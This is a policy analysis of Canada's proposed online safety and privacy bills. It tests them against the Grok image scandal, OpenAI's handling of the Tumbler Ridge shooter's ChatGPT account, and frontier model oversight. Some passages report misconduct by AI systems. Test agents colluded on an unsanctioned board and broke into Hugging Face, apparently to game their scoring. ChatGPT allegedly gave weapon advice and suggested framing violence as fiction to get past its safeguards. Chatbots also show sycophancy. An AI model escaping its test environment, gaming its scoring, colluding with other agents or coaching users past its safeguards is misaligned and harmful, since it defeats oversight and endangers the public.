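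The maximum penalty would depend on the revenue of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and its subsidiaries, which have included X and xAI since 2 February 2026. Every $10 billion in group revenue would add $300 million to the maximum. A penalty in 2027 would depend on the group's 2026 revenue, even though SpaceX did not own X or xAI when Grok made most of the images. Against a penalty in 2026, X and xAI could have argued that SpaceX's 2025 revenue should not count because they were not yet part of its group.

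X and xAI could each have received a penalty for its own breaches. But even a very large penalty would have come after the harm, and neither bill would have made xAI prove that the editing button was safe before launching it. xAI had written a privacy assessment but misjudged the risk. Requiring such an assessment would not have prevented the harm unless someone outside the company had checked it before the launch.

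### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself. Five of the dead were children aged 11 to 13. The Government of British Columbia (2026) says the attack wounded 27 others.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company's systems for detecting misuse, including the furthering of violence, had flagged the account. Employees then reviewed the conversations, according to The Decoder. The company confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) that staff considered referring the account to police. They decided against it because the account did not appear to meet the threshold, quoted by SeekYourSounds, of "an imminent and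 credible risk of serious physical harm to others". CFJC Today (2026) reports that the shooter's use of ChatGPT had concerned some of the staff.

The RCMP, the federal police force that investigated the shooting, confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says that OpenAI did not mention the account at a planned meeting with its officials the day after the shooting. OpenAI asked them for an RCMP contact the day after the meeting.

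The ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered her second account only after the RCMP released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

The content of her conversations with ChatGPT is less well established. In September the American magazine Mother Jones reported on alleged conversations in which ChatGPT vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers a second media report, from November, alleging that ChatGPT gave advice on assembling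 and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. The Canadian Press also reports several lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a coroner's inquest, which may test these allegations. In July the province was preparing its own lawsuit with lawyers in British Columbia and California, according to CP24's *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says* (2026).

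### What OpenAI changed

Federal ministers met OpenAI's representatives in late February and told them to change how the company alerts police. According to The Logic, Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make the changes itself if OpenAI did not do so very quickly.

OpenAI responded within days. In a letter to Solomon dated 26 February, its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), set out several changes. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) lists a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break the rules on violence. OpenAI also said it would report credible threats even if the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The Logic quotes the letter as saying that the company would have referred the account it banned in June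 2025 under the new criteria.

In March Altman agreed to a review of cases that OpenAI had flagged and to involve Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing in its safety decisions, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026). Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

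### Applying Bill C-34 to Tumbler Ridge

Bill C-34 would have required OpenAI to interrupt a dangerous conversation but not to tell the police about it. The table compares the bill's two thresholds with OpenAI's own.

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy in June 2025 | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Tell the police | No, OpenAI sets the policy |
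| OpenAI's policy since February 2026 | Credible threat, even with no stated target or time | Tell the police | No, OpenAI sets the policy |
| Section 51 of the Digital Safety Act | User expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone | Interrupt the chat and direct the user to a crisis service | Yes |
| Guidelines under section 17 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | Tell the RCMP | No |

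#### Interrupting the conversation

Section 51 does not require a threat to be imminent or credible, so it could have applied to conversations that OpenAI decided not to report. OpenAI has not published those conversations, and it is unknown whether they expressed an intention to hurt anyone. If the shooter presented her plans as fiction, as Mother Jones alleges, section 51 may not have applied.

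An interruption might help someone who is wavering, because it offers them a person to talk to, but someone determined to kill can ignore the referral. The section does not specify how long the chatbot must wait before resuming the conversation, and the bill does not expressly require a company to keep a banned user from opening another account.

If ChatGPT praised the idea of an attack, the duty to reduce the risk of encouraging violence would matter more than the crisis rule. Advice on weapon parts is harder to fit into the bill because instructions do not necessarily encourage anyone to use them, and the bill's ban on providing "training, skills or expertise" for violence applies only to acts with a political, religious or ideological purpose. The Commission could cover such advice by adding a type of harmful behaviour in regulations.

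In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, says the bill's effectiveness depends on how such details are worked out.

#### Disclosing the criteria for calling police

Section 58 would require OpenAI's digital safety plan to include any criteria for notifying police, the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The public version would have to leave out those circumstances and anything else about notifications that could harm an investigation.

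The Commission would therefore have known that OpenAI reported only imminent threats, and could have questioned that policy before the shooting. But it would not have learned about this account from the plan, which covers the cases a company reports and not those it considers reporting but decides against. An inspector could demand records of those cases. A simple amendment requiring the plan to state how many there were would show the Commission where to look.

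#### Guidelines on when to call

Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP, what information it should provide and how. The Commission must first consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and must give the Privacy Commissioner its reasons if it rejects a recommendation.

The guidelines could have made the biggest difference in this case. They start from a reasonable suspicion of risk, which is well below the threshold OpenAI used in 2025. OpenAI's reviewers had already read the conversations and considered calling the police, and clear official advice might have settled the matter. Nobody can know whether the police, if called, would have prevented the attack.

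However, ignoring the guidelines would not be a violation, so the Commission could not fine a company for it. The bill's strongest penalties would not apply to the OpenAI decision that the public has criticised most.

Section 52 might offer a way around this. It requires chatbot companies to follow any regulations the Commission makes on handling users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. On a broad reading, those regulations could require companies to call the police. A company would reply that Parliament chose guidelines for this purpose and asked for a later review of whether to go further. It would also have a good privacy argument, because the bill requires the Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner on the guidelines but not on regulations under section 52.

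#### The later review

Section 128 requires the minister to start a review of the act within three years of the section taking effect. The report on the review must assess, after consultation with the RCMP, how well companies' measures for notifying police are working, and recommend whether to make notification compulsory. The report is due within a year of the end of the review, but there is no deadline for finishing the review. Parliament would then have to pass an amendment to make notification compulsory.

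### The dispute over a duty to notify police

After the shooting, British Columbia asked Ottawa for a compulsory duty. When Bill C-34 appeared without one, Attorney General Niki Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short. Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that Miller told her the government preferred guidelines. In September, Sharma also asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

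The main argument for a duty to report is that reporting now depends on each company's judgment. OpenAI lowered its reporting threshold after eight people had died and ministers had threatened to legislate. It could raise the threshold again, and a competitor with fewer staff might never have one. Canadian law already requires internet companies to report child sexual abuse material, so compulsory reporting is not new.

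But abuse material is illegal in itself, whereas a report about a possible killer is a prediction. Suppose five million Canadians use a chatbot and five of them are planning an attack. A system that catches all five and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Human reviewers could dismiss many of these, but a company facing a fine for missing a killer would tend to report doubtful cases. OpenAI has defended its caution by pointing to the distress a police visit can cause. People struggling with violent thoughts might also stop confiding in a chatbot, and so never see the crisis referral that section 51 is meant to give them.

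A duty could also discourage companies from looking for threats. OpenAI found the account because it chose to scan for misuse, and the bill does not require such scanning. If finding a threat created a legal risk and missing one did not, a company could protect itself by scanning less.

A narrow duty to report would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only when an employee has reviewed a conversation and has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That would keep software from sending reports automatically and would make the standard in section 17 compulsory for cases a company already knows about. Parliament would still need to protect reviewers who make honest mistakes and limit what the police can do with the conversations. To counter companies' incentive to avoid reviewing conversations, it would also have to require some scanning,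 which would increase surveillance of private chats.

Miller cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the heritage committee, but as of 5 December the committee had not added a duty to notify police. The proposals MediaPolicy.ca highlights from the hearings mostly concern age checks, addictive design, hate speech and digital literacy.

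## What the Commission would not oversee: the development of advanced AI models

Grok and ChatGPT were both open to the public during the events in those two cases, and the bills regulate such services. The bills have far less effect on models that companies are still building or testing, although much of the alarm in September was about those models.

On 10 November a reporter in Vancouver asked Solomon whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI, since several AI chief executives had said the technology may be moving too fast. According to *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026), Solomon said the "alignment problem" was a real concern and described it as the risk that an AI system "goes rogue" and does something people did not expect. His domestic response began with his privacy bill and a regulator that will "have teeth to hold big tech accountable", neither of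 which would make a model less likely to go rogue.

### What the bills require of a model developer

People who want rules for developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones at any given time, usually ask for safety tests before release, reports to the government when something goes wrong, and enough security to prevent theft of the model. Bill C-34 requires none of these, and its duties fall on a service's operator rather than the model's developer.

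OpenAI operates a chatbot as well as developing models, so it would have to assess ChatGPT's risks in a digital safety plan. Those risks concern what the chatbot tells its users and how it treats them. The bill comes closest to covering catastrophic misuse in its definition of terrorist content, which includes training someone for an attack. A company would have to reduce the risk that its public chatbot provides such training, but would not have to test a model for that ability before releasing it.

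Bill C-34 has no transparency measures for frontier models like those in California and New York, although the technology lawyer Sookman (2026) writes in *Canada's Bill C-34* that it "does include" them. Sookman probably meant "does not", since the next sentence praises the government for avoiding the approach of the EU's AI Act.

Bill C-36 covers security and incidents only where personal information is involved. According to DLA Piper, it keeps the duty to notify the regulator and the people affected after a data breach. OpenAI might therefore have to report the theft of ChatGPT's chat logs, but it would have to report the theft of its best model's weights only if they counted as personal information, which the bill leaves unsettled.

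The gap also affects some ordinary consumer problems, such as sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026) reports that Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, wants Ottawa to go further in addressing it. Sycophancy often starts in training, when people rate a model's answers and favour the agreeable ones. The Commission could add it to the list of harmful behaviours and order a company to reduce it, but only after the product had reached the public.

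### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

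Even if both bills had been in force and ChatGPT had been a regulated service, the agents would have fallen outside the definition of a "chatbot service" in the House of Commons of Canada text. They met parts (a) and (e) of the definition, because they communicated over the internet and nobody had scripted their output. But part (b) requires a system to be available on a website or app open to the public in Canada, and the agents were running in an internal test, which is enough to exclude them. It is also doubtful that they met part (c), because they were carrying out a task, not conversing with a user.

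The Commission would already regulate ChatGPT, but OpenAI's duties would cover only that service. If the agents ran on the same model as ChatGPT, an inspector could demand records to find out whether ChatGPT had the same flaw. The break-in itself would still not violate any duty.

It would not count as harmful content either. To meet the definition of content that incites violence, content must encourage or threaten physical violence or property damage, and an agent that quietly steals a password does neither. The definition also mentions "serious disruption of an essential service, facility or system", but disruption alone is not enough. The result under Bill C-34 would be the same if the agents had broken into a Canadian hospital.

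Regulations could add hacking to the harmful behaviours that chatbot companies must guard against. This would be worthwhile because companies now sell agents that act on a user's behalf, and one could break into a system while carrying out a task. The change would cover agents only if they were part of a regulated chatbot service, so tests inside a laboratory would remain outside the bill.

The bill's definition of a regulated service fits Hugging Face better than the agents that attacked it. Hugging Face is a public website where people share content, so a lawyer could argue that it is a social media service. The privacy act might also require Hugging Face to report the breach if it exposed personal information. OpenAI could face a privacy penalty if its agents collected Canadians' personal information without consent, which is the most realistic way either bill could lead to a penalty.

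Hacking is already a crime in Canada, but a prosecutor has to prove intent. That is difficult when a company's staff did not mean for their software to attack anyone.

### Why Ottawa chose targeted laws

The government settled its approach on 4 June, six days before it introduced Bill C-34, when it published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), titled "AI for All". Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the five-year plan announces no general AI statute to replace the failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The plan instead promises privacy and online safety laws and protection for elections.

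The strategy's main goal is to get Canadians to use AI. According to the strategy, 12% of businesses do so now, and the target is 60% by 2034. Safety matters largely because people will not adopt technology they distrust. The strategy acknowledges that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but it treats low trust and low literacy as the main constraints on adoption, and offers free training. Training may reassure people who know little about AI, but it is a poor answer to the September warnings, some of which came from people who build the models.

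Industry's objections to the old bill were also a reason against writing a new one. According to a bulletin on Legal 500, a site that publishes law firms' updates, a law potentially stricter than Europe's seemed "untenable for a middle power" that wanted to attract and keep AI companies.

Another reason Solomon gave in Vancouver was that AI is already regulated in many settings. For example, a company cannot release an AI medical device without approval. This is a good argument for leaving medical AI to the health regulator, which knows more about patients than a general AI regulator would. But it applies only to products that fall within some regulator's field, and a general-purpose model in a laboratory does not.

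Senators had pressed Solomon on this in April, before the strategy came out. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of the session, records Senator Arnot asking whether AI governance would rest on enforceable legal standards or on standards that organizations set themselves. Solomon replied that the government would "not rely simply on self-regulation", but needed "good information to make good law". Senator Petitclerc pointed out that AI platforms in Canada had no binding duties comparable to Europe's to protect children.

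Bill C-34 largely answers Petitclerc. For frontier developers, the strategy promises only that Canada will "proactively work with" them and with other countries to guard against cyber and national security threats. It also plans a certification program to help people identify trustworthy AI products. The strategy says that monitoring and reporting AI incidents helps people make informed choices, but none of the actions it then lists would require a company to report an incident.

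Canada also has a voluntary code of conduct on safety, transparency, fairness and oversight. Solomon told senators that 48 organizations had signed it, including IBM, TELUS and Cohere, and acknowledged that it is not binding.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is the federal body that comes closest to overseeing model development. The government launched it in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. The strategy doubles that, and the new money is for tracking emerging risks, technical research and evaluating models. The government's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page says the institute supports the "safe and responsible development and deployment of AI". In November Solomon added model release and incident reporting to the things the institute looks at.

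The institute cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or report an incident, and neither bill would change that. Bill C-34 has sections on consulting the telecommunications regulator, the Privacy Commissioner and the RCMP, but none on consulting the institute. The Commission could therefore investigate a chatbot without asking the government's specialists how the model works.

The institute's access depends on what companies agree to. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Solomon asked OpenAI to let the institute examine its safety protocols. He told the Senate in April that the work was under way and that its findings would help him decide what regulation was suitable. The strategy's chapter on safety, published seven weeks later, does not mention any findings. Reviewing protocols is also much more limited than testing a model, because it can show how a company handles a dangerous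 user but not what an unreleased model can do.

Anthropic had decided not to release its Claude Mythos model publicly, and was letting selected organizations use it to find weaknesses in their own systems through a project called Glasswing. Senator Carignan asked whether Canadian agencies would get access. Solomon had met Anthropic's senior leaders that morning and called the talks "very productive", but would not say whether Canada was part of the project. He said the institute was involved in the talks.

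Voluntary access can still be valuable. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several companies' models before release under voluntary agreements, and Solomon says Canada has partnered with Britain to track alignment problems. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) promises that the Canadian institute's evaluations will be "transparent". A simple way to keep that promise would be to publish the institute's methods and results for a leading model so that outsiders could check them.

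Solomon also argues that solving the alignment problem requires building better AI, and cites Bengio's work. Jäger puts the investment by Canada and Germany at $150 million, half the maximum that Solomon announced in September. The research might eventually produce safer models, but other developers would be free to ignore it.

### The proposed Technology Stability Board

On 22 September, six days after promising a regulator "with teeth", Solomon spoke with G7 counterparts about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had raised AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. Prime Minister Mark Carney had said the week before that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

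By 10 November the board was still a proposal. Solomon said it would let countries cooperate on testing, evaluation, incident reporting and model release. He named no country that had agreed to join and gave no budget or starting date. Seven weeks is too short a time in diplomacy to conclude from this that the idea has failed.

Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018 and knows the model well. The G20 set up the Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate financial rules and monitor whether members follow them. It cannot force countries to act, so it relies on members to apply its standards through their own laws and regulators. Canada has a strong bank regulator to do this.

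Canada has no equivalent for AI developers. If the new board agreed that companies should report serious incidents, Ottawa would need a law requiring it and someone to receive the reports. The Commission could take on that job, since it would already have inspectors and the power to issue orders and penalties. But Parliament would have to change the Commission's mandate, and the Commission would have to hire people who understand frontier models.

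### What the European Union can do

The EU has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it calls models with "systemic risk".

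| | EU, for models with systemic risk | Canada, under the two bills |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for serious risks | Required | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required | Only breaches involving personal information |
| Security | Must protect the model | Must protect personal information |
| Regulator's access | Can evaluate the model | Can demand records about a regulated chatbot |
| Power to stop a product | Can restrict the model's access to the market | Can order changes to a regulated chatbot, or its suspension |

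Bill C-34 sets the same percentage, so Canada's weakness here is in what the Commission could fine companies for, rather than in the size of the fines. It could fine OpenAI 3% of its revenue over how ChatGPT treated a user, but it could not fine the company for testing its next model carelessly.

The Hugging Face break-in will show how far the European powers extend. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, Europe's rules also fail to cover the most worrying experiments, though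 the gap would be smaller than Canada's because the duties would still apply to models already on the European market.

### Should Canada regulate developers alone?

There is a serious case for waiting. Most frontier models come from companies in the United States and China, where Canadian inspectors have no authority. Ottawa's main threat would be to keep a model out of Canada. That threat is weaker than the European Union's because Canada has about 41 million people to the EU's 450 million, and a company might decide that complying was not worth the trouble. Canadians would then lose the product while the company went on developing it elsewhere. They might also lose help with security. Carignan wanted Canadian agencies to get Mythos as soon as possible, and threatening to ban a company's products would make it awkward to ask for early access.

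Canada could most easily regulate its own companies. According to the strategy, it has one of the world's few frontier model companies. A strict Canadian law could burden that company, or push it to move, without making OpenAI any more careful. Separate national tests would also waste scarce expertise, and the US government's hostility to foreign technology rules makes acting alone riskier.

These are good reasons not to create a Canadian licence for frontier models, but much weaker reasons to ask nothing of developers. Sookman points out that California and New York have enacted transparency rules for frontier models, and both have fewer people than Canada. California has more leverage because many of the companies are based there, but New York has much less of that advantage. Canada could require any frontier developer that sells to Canadians to send Ottawa the safety documents and incident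 reports it already has to give other governments. This would be little extra work for the companies, and the Safety Institute would no longer have to rely on their goodwill to learn about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

It would be difficult to add oversight of model development to Bill C-34 now, because once a bill has passed second reading, a committee generally cannot accept amendments that go beyond the bill's scope. MPs could probably require a chatbot company to report serious incidents involving the model behind its service. A duty covering unreleased models would probably need a separate bill, which the government has not proposed.

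## Who would control the Commission

Bill C-34 leaves many rules to be written later, so it matters a lot who writes them. Cabinet would choose every member of the Commission, set their pay and decide whether to reappoint them. But the bill does not give cabinet or the minister the power to tell members how to decide a case or to overturn their decision.

### Members and chairperson

The House of Commons text of the bill gives the Commission three to five full-time members, so critics who speak of five appointees are using the maximum. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years, staggered where possible so that no more than half end in the same year. They must be Canadian citizens or permanent residents. The bill does not require them to have any knowledge of technology, children or law.

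Members hold office "during good behaviour", so cabinet can remove them only for cause, meaning a serious reason such as misconduct, and would have to treat them fairly. A ruling that embarrassed the government would not be enough, and a member removed over one could challenge the removal in the Federal Court. Cabinet can also suspend a member with pay in "exceptional circumstances" while it considers removal. The bill gives as examples allegations of serious misconduct or of a risk to employees' health and safety, but it does not limit cabinet to these or set a time limit on suspensions.

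The chairperson's position is less secure. Cabinet designates one member as chairperson, and the bill does not set a term for that role or protect it separately. In 2008 cabinet removed Linda Keen as president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission during a dispute over a reactor shutdown. Her seat as a member had the same "good behaviour" protection, but the Federal Court held that the presidency did not. A chairperson who resisted the government could therefore keep a seat on the Commission but lose control of its staff and of how it divides the work.

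Until the Commission first has a chairperson and two other members, the chairperson "comprises the Commission" and has all its powers. A second member appointed during that period would have no vote. In *The Commission*, Geist (2026) warns that one person could set the standards for age checks, order content removed and impose penalties.

The bill's text supports that reading. It even lets the lone chairperson make regulations, a power that the full Commission may not delegate to a single member. Hiring staff and renting offices before all the members arrive does not require the power to fine companies such as Meta. The bill sets no deadline for appointing the other members. Once three members are in office, the arrangement ends permanently, even if some of them later leave.

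### Who decides what

| | What it controls | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Which services the act covers, which of them must keep out under-16s, the takedown deadlines, the fees companies pay and when the act starts | Must find a significant risk before it designates a small service |
| The Commission | Most of the detailed rules, exemptions from the age limit, investigations, orders and penalties | Must consult, publish draft regulations and consider rights when it writes rules |
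| The minister | Requests for reports and information, studies of new types of service, and agreements between the Commission and federal departments | Cannot demand personal information |

Cabinet's control over coverage may matter more than its control over appointments. A government could protect a chatbot company without pressuring the Commission, by setting the user threshold above the company's number of users and declining to designate it. The Commission could then do nothing about how the chatbot treated people.

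The minister's powers are mostly about information. Under section 118, the minister can ask for a report on anything within the Commission's mandate, and must table it in both houses within 15 sitting days of receiving it. Section 124 lets the minister demand information relevant to cabinet's regulations or to keeping the act effective and up to date. That can include company secrets and parts of a whistleblower's submission, which the minister must keep confidential. The exclusion for personal information should prevent the minister from getting the whistleblower's name, but another section expressly allows the Commission to disclose confidential details about an employee's identity if section 124 requires it. Parliament should clarify this, because an engineer may not want to trust a politician with a complaint about a company the government is courting.

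### How one rule would become binding

Suppose the Commission wanted video platforms to turn off autoplay by default on children's accounts. The rule would go through these steps:

1. Section 21 requires regulated services to build in the child-protection features "set out in the regulations". It names no features, so it has no practical effect until the regulations exist.
2. The Commission drafts a regulation under section 126(1)(b), which covers account options for children, parental controls and "other age-appropriate design features".
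3. It consults the Privacy Commissioner, and has to give the Privacy Commissioner a reason for any recommendation it does not follow.
4. It takes into account freedom of expression, equality, privacy, and the needs and perspectives of Indigenous peoples, as section 18 requires.
5. It publishes the draft in the *Canada Gazette*, the government's official journal, and gives companies and other interested people a reasonable chance to comment.
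6. It adopts the final regulation. If it has changed the draft in response to comments, it does not have to publish the new version for another round.

From the date the regulation takes effect, a platform that left autoplay on would commit a violation and could face a penalty.

Neither cabinet nor Parliament has to approve the rule. A joint committee of MPs and senators reviews federal regulations, but mainly for legal defects, so it would consider whether the Commission had the power to regulate autoplay, not whether doing so was wise. The Commission also does not have to make any regulations on design features, and without them section 21 would impose no design requirements.

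### The rules nobody has written

Geist's criticism that the bill leaves 50 decisions for later has become the standard one. He told the heritage committee that cabinet would make 19 of them and the Commission 31. Maanit Zemel, a Toronto internet lawyer quoted by Canadian Lawyer, sees only "fragments of a plan to maybe do something in the future".

Section 126 lists 31 headings under which the Commission can make regulations, and they vary a lot in importance. About seven would shape what people experience online, including those on design features, age checks, measures against harmful content and the list of harmful chatbot behaviours. Most of the others deal with procedure, such as how long companies keep records or how they publish their safety plans. Five concern researchers' access to data. The count also doesn't show how much the Commission would decide, because a single heading covers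 required measures on harmful content, synthetic content, chatbot crises and chatbot behaviour.

Some of this delegation makes sense, because Parliament takes years to amend a law and a list of dangerous design features written in 2026 could be out of date by 2029. One government MP gave a less convincing defence, claiming, according to Geist, that settling everything in the bill would make it 1,500 pages long. But the bill sets out the tests for an acceptable age check in five short paragraphs, and it could set out the safeguards a platform would need for an exemption from the age limit just as briefly.

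Rachael Thomas, the Conservative critic, asked about those safeguards when second reading began in October. *Regulator First, Rules Later* (Geist, 2026) reports that Miller replied that the "bar would be quite high" and that the way to protect children was to have a regulator that could write the guidelines. Miller also said MPs could debate whether the regulator or "perhaps even" the committee should set the standards. That was a useful concession, because it means the minister does not think the details have to wait for the Commission.

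### How independent would it be?

Thomas also sees "big questions" about the scope of the Commission's authority, and opposition MPs want more transparency about the regulator (Collins, 2026, *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*). The Justice Centre (2026), a legal advocacy group in Calgary, calls the Commission's powers "sweeping and largely undefined".

"Sweeping" is fair, but "largely undefined" is only partly right. The bill describes in detail how the Commission can inspect a company, issue an order or impose a penalty, but it leaves much of the conduct that could lead to a penalty undefined.

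The bill provides for more transparency than its critics tend to acknowledge. It puts the Commission under the Access to Information Act, so journalists and the public could request its records, subject to the usual exemptions. The Commission would also have to report every year on its orders, inspections and the complaints it received, and the minister would have to table the report in Parliament. But nobody could compel members to testify about what they learned in their work, and the Commission could hold a hearing in private if it thought that served the public interest.

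According to Schuler, OpenMedia told the heritage committee that the Commission's structure would give it less protection from the government than the Privacy Commissioner has. The group also said the Commission would have less control over its money than the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. Both comparisons are accurate. Both houses of Parliament approve the Privacy Commissioner's appointment, and cabinet can remove the commissioner only if both houses request it. The CRTC makes its own regulations, with the Treasury Board's approval, on the fees that fund most of its work, whereas cabinet would decide whether regulated services pay for the new Commission and how much. Until cabinet decided to charge them, the Commission would depend on the government's budget.

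However, cabinet can remove members only for cause and cannot reverse their decisions. This gives them some distance from cabinet, so Schuler goes too far in warning that the Commission would lack arm's-length independence. Reappointment is a more realistic source of pressure. A member in the fourth year of a five-year term who wants another has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who will decide. Appointing members for a single, longer term would remove that reason.

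#### Advocate and judge

The Commission would also support users and advocate for the public interest on "systemic issues related to online safety". Bill C-63 would have given the advocacy role to a separate Digital Safety Ombudsperson, but Bill C-34 drops that office (privacylawyer.ca, 2026). Geist thinks it is unfair for the same body to advocate for a platform's users and penalise the platform.

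The word "systemic" should keep the Commission from taking one user's side in a dispute it may have to decide. But if the Commission campaigned against endless scrolling and then penalised a platform for it, the platform could still argue that the Commission's members had already made up their minds. A separate ombudsperson would avoid this problem and could also criticise the Commission, but it would be another office to set up and fund.

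In *Four things to watch out for in the Digital Safety Act*, Taylor Owen urged the government to amend C-63 but keep its basic design, which included an independent regulator. Owen supports regulating platforms, so people who want the bill to fail are not the only ones who want an independent body.

### Is the design unusual?

The appointment rules are ordinary by Canadian standards and nearly identical to those in the CRTC's statute. Ministers also largely choose the board of Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act.

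| | The Commission | CRTC | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | Cabinet | Cabinet | Ministers appoint the chair and other non-executives, and the board chooses its executives |
| Term | Up to five years, renewable | Up to five years, renewable | Fixed terms, typically four years for the chair |
| Removal | By cabinet, for cause | By cabinet, for cause | By the minister, on grounds such as misbehaviour or unfitness |
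| Parliament's say in appointments | None | None | MPs question the proposed chair but cannot block the choice |
| Government's power over policy | None over the Commission's own rules | Cabinet can issue policy directions | The minister can order changes to online safety codes on limited grounds |
| Parliament's say in the rules | No vote | No vote | Either house can reject a draft online safety code |

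The Commission would have more freedom in individual cases than the CRTC, which critics hold up as a better model, but less control over its money. Cabinet can give the CRTC general policy directions and can send back or overturn some of its decisions. In 2022, cabinet sent back the CRTC's decision renewing the licences of the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada. Bill C-34 gives cabinet no such powers over the Commission.

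The CRTC's statute has one protection that Bill C-34 lacks, a bar on members with a financial interest in a telecommunications business. The new Commission would have to rely on the general Conflict of Interest Act, which requires full-time cabinet appointees to sell shares in public companies or put them in a blind trust. That should deal with a member who owns Meta stock, but many technology companies are private, so a specific bar would be sensible as well.

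Britain's main advantage is that outsiders examine the appointment and the rules. In 2021 an assessment panel found that Paul Dacre, a former newspaper editor whom the government favoured for Ofcom's chair, was not suitable. Ministers could have appointed him anyway, but they would have had to defend the choice in public. They restarted the competition instead, and Dacre later withdrew. Bill C-34 would not force a Canadian minister to defend such a choice in public, though the government could choose to hold an open competition.

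### Could it censor lawful speech?

The Commission could order a platform to block a particular post only if the post fell into one of the two sexual categories. Geist, who is otherwise alarmed by the Commission's powers, agrees that they do not extend to individual posts that foment hatred or incite violence. For that content, the Commission would judge the platform's overall measures. Because the platform's duty concerns risk across a whole service, an order to delete one hateful post would be hard to justify.

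Critics have a better argument that companies would censor users to stay out of trouble, which MediaPolicy.ca calls "censorship-by-proxy". The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* argues that if judges and lawyers struggle to decide what counts as hatred, companies worried about fines will block too much. It also predicts that chatbots will avoid unpopular views on subjects such as immigration and gender identity.

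This is plausible because a platform that leaves up a hateful post adds to the evidence against it, but it loses very little by removing a lawful one. The Charter would not help the person whose lawful post was removed, because it binds governments and regulators but generally not private companies.

Conservatives want to replace the bill's definition of hatred with the stricter criminal standard, which MediaPolicy.ca describes as "intense and extreme" hate speech. The change might make less difference than either side suggests. The bill's "detestation or vilification" closely follows a test the Supreme Court of Canada used in 2013, when it upheld the core of Saskatchewan's ban on hateful publications, and the Court reserved those words for extreme feelings. A stricter definition would still give companies a clearer reason to leave harsh opinions up, though they could still remove whatever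 they liked under their own rules.

#### What the safeguards would do

Miller told reporters on 1 December that the bill's protections for expression are adequate, according to Karadeglija. Three sections do most of the work:

- Section 12, which generally frees companies from having to search for harmful content, removes one reason to scan everything people write.
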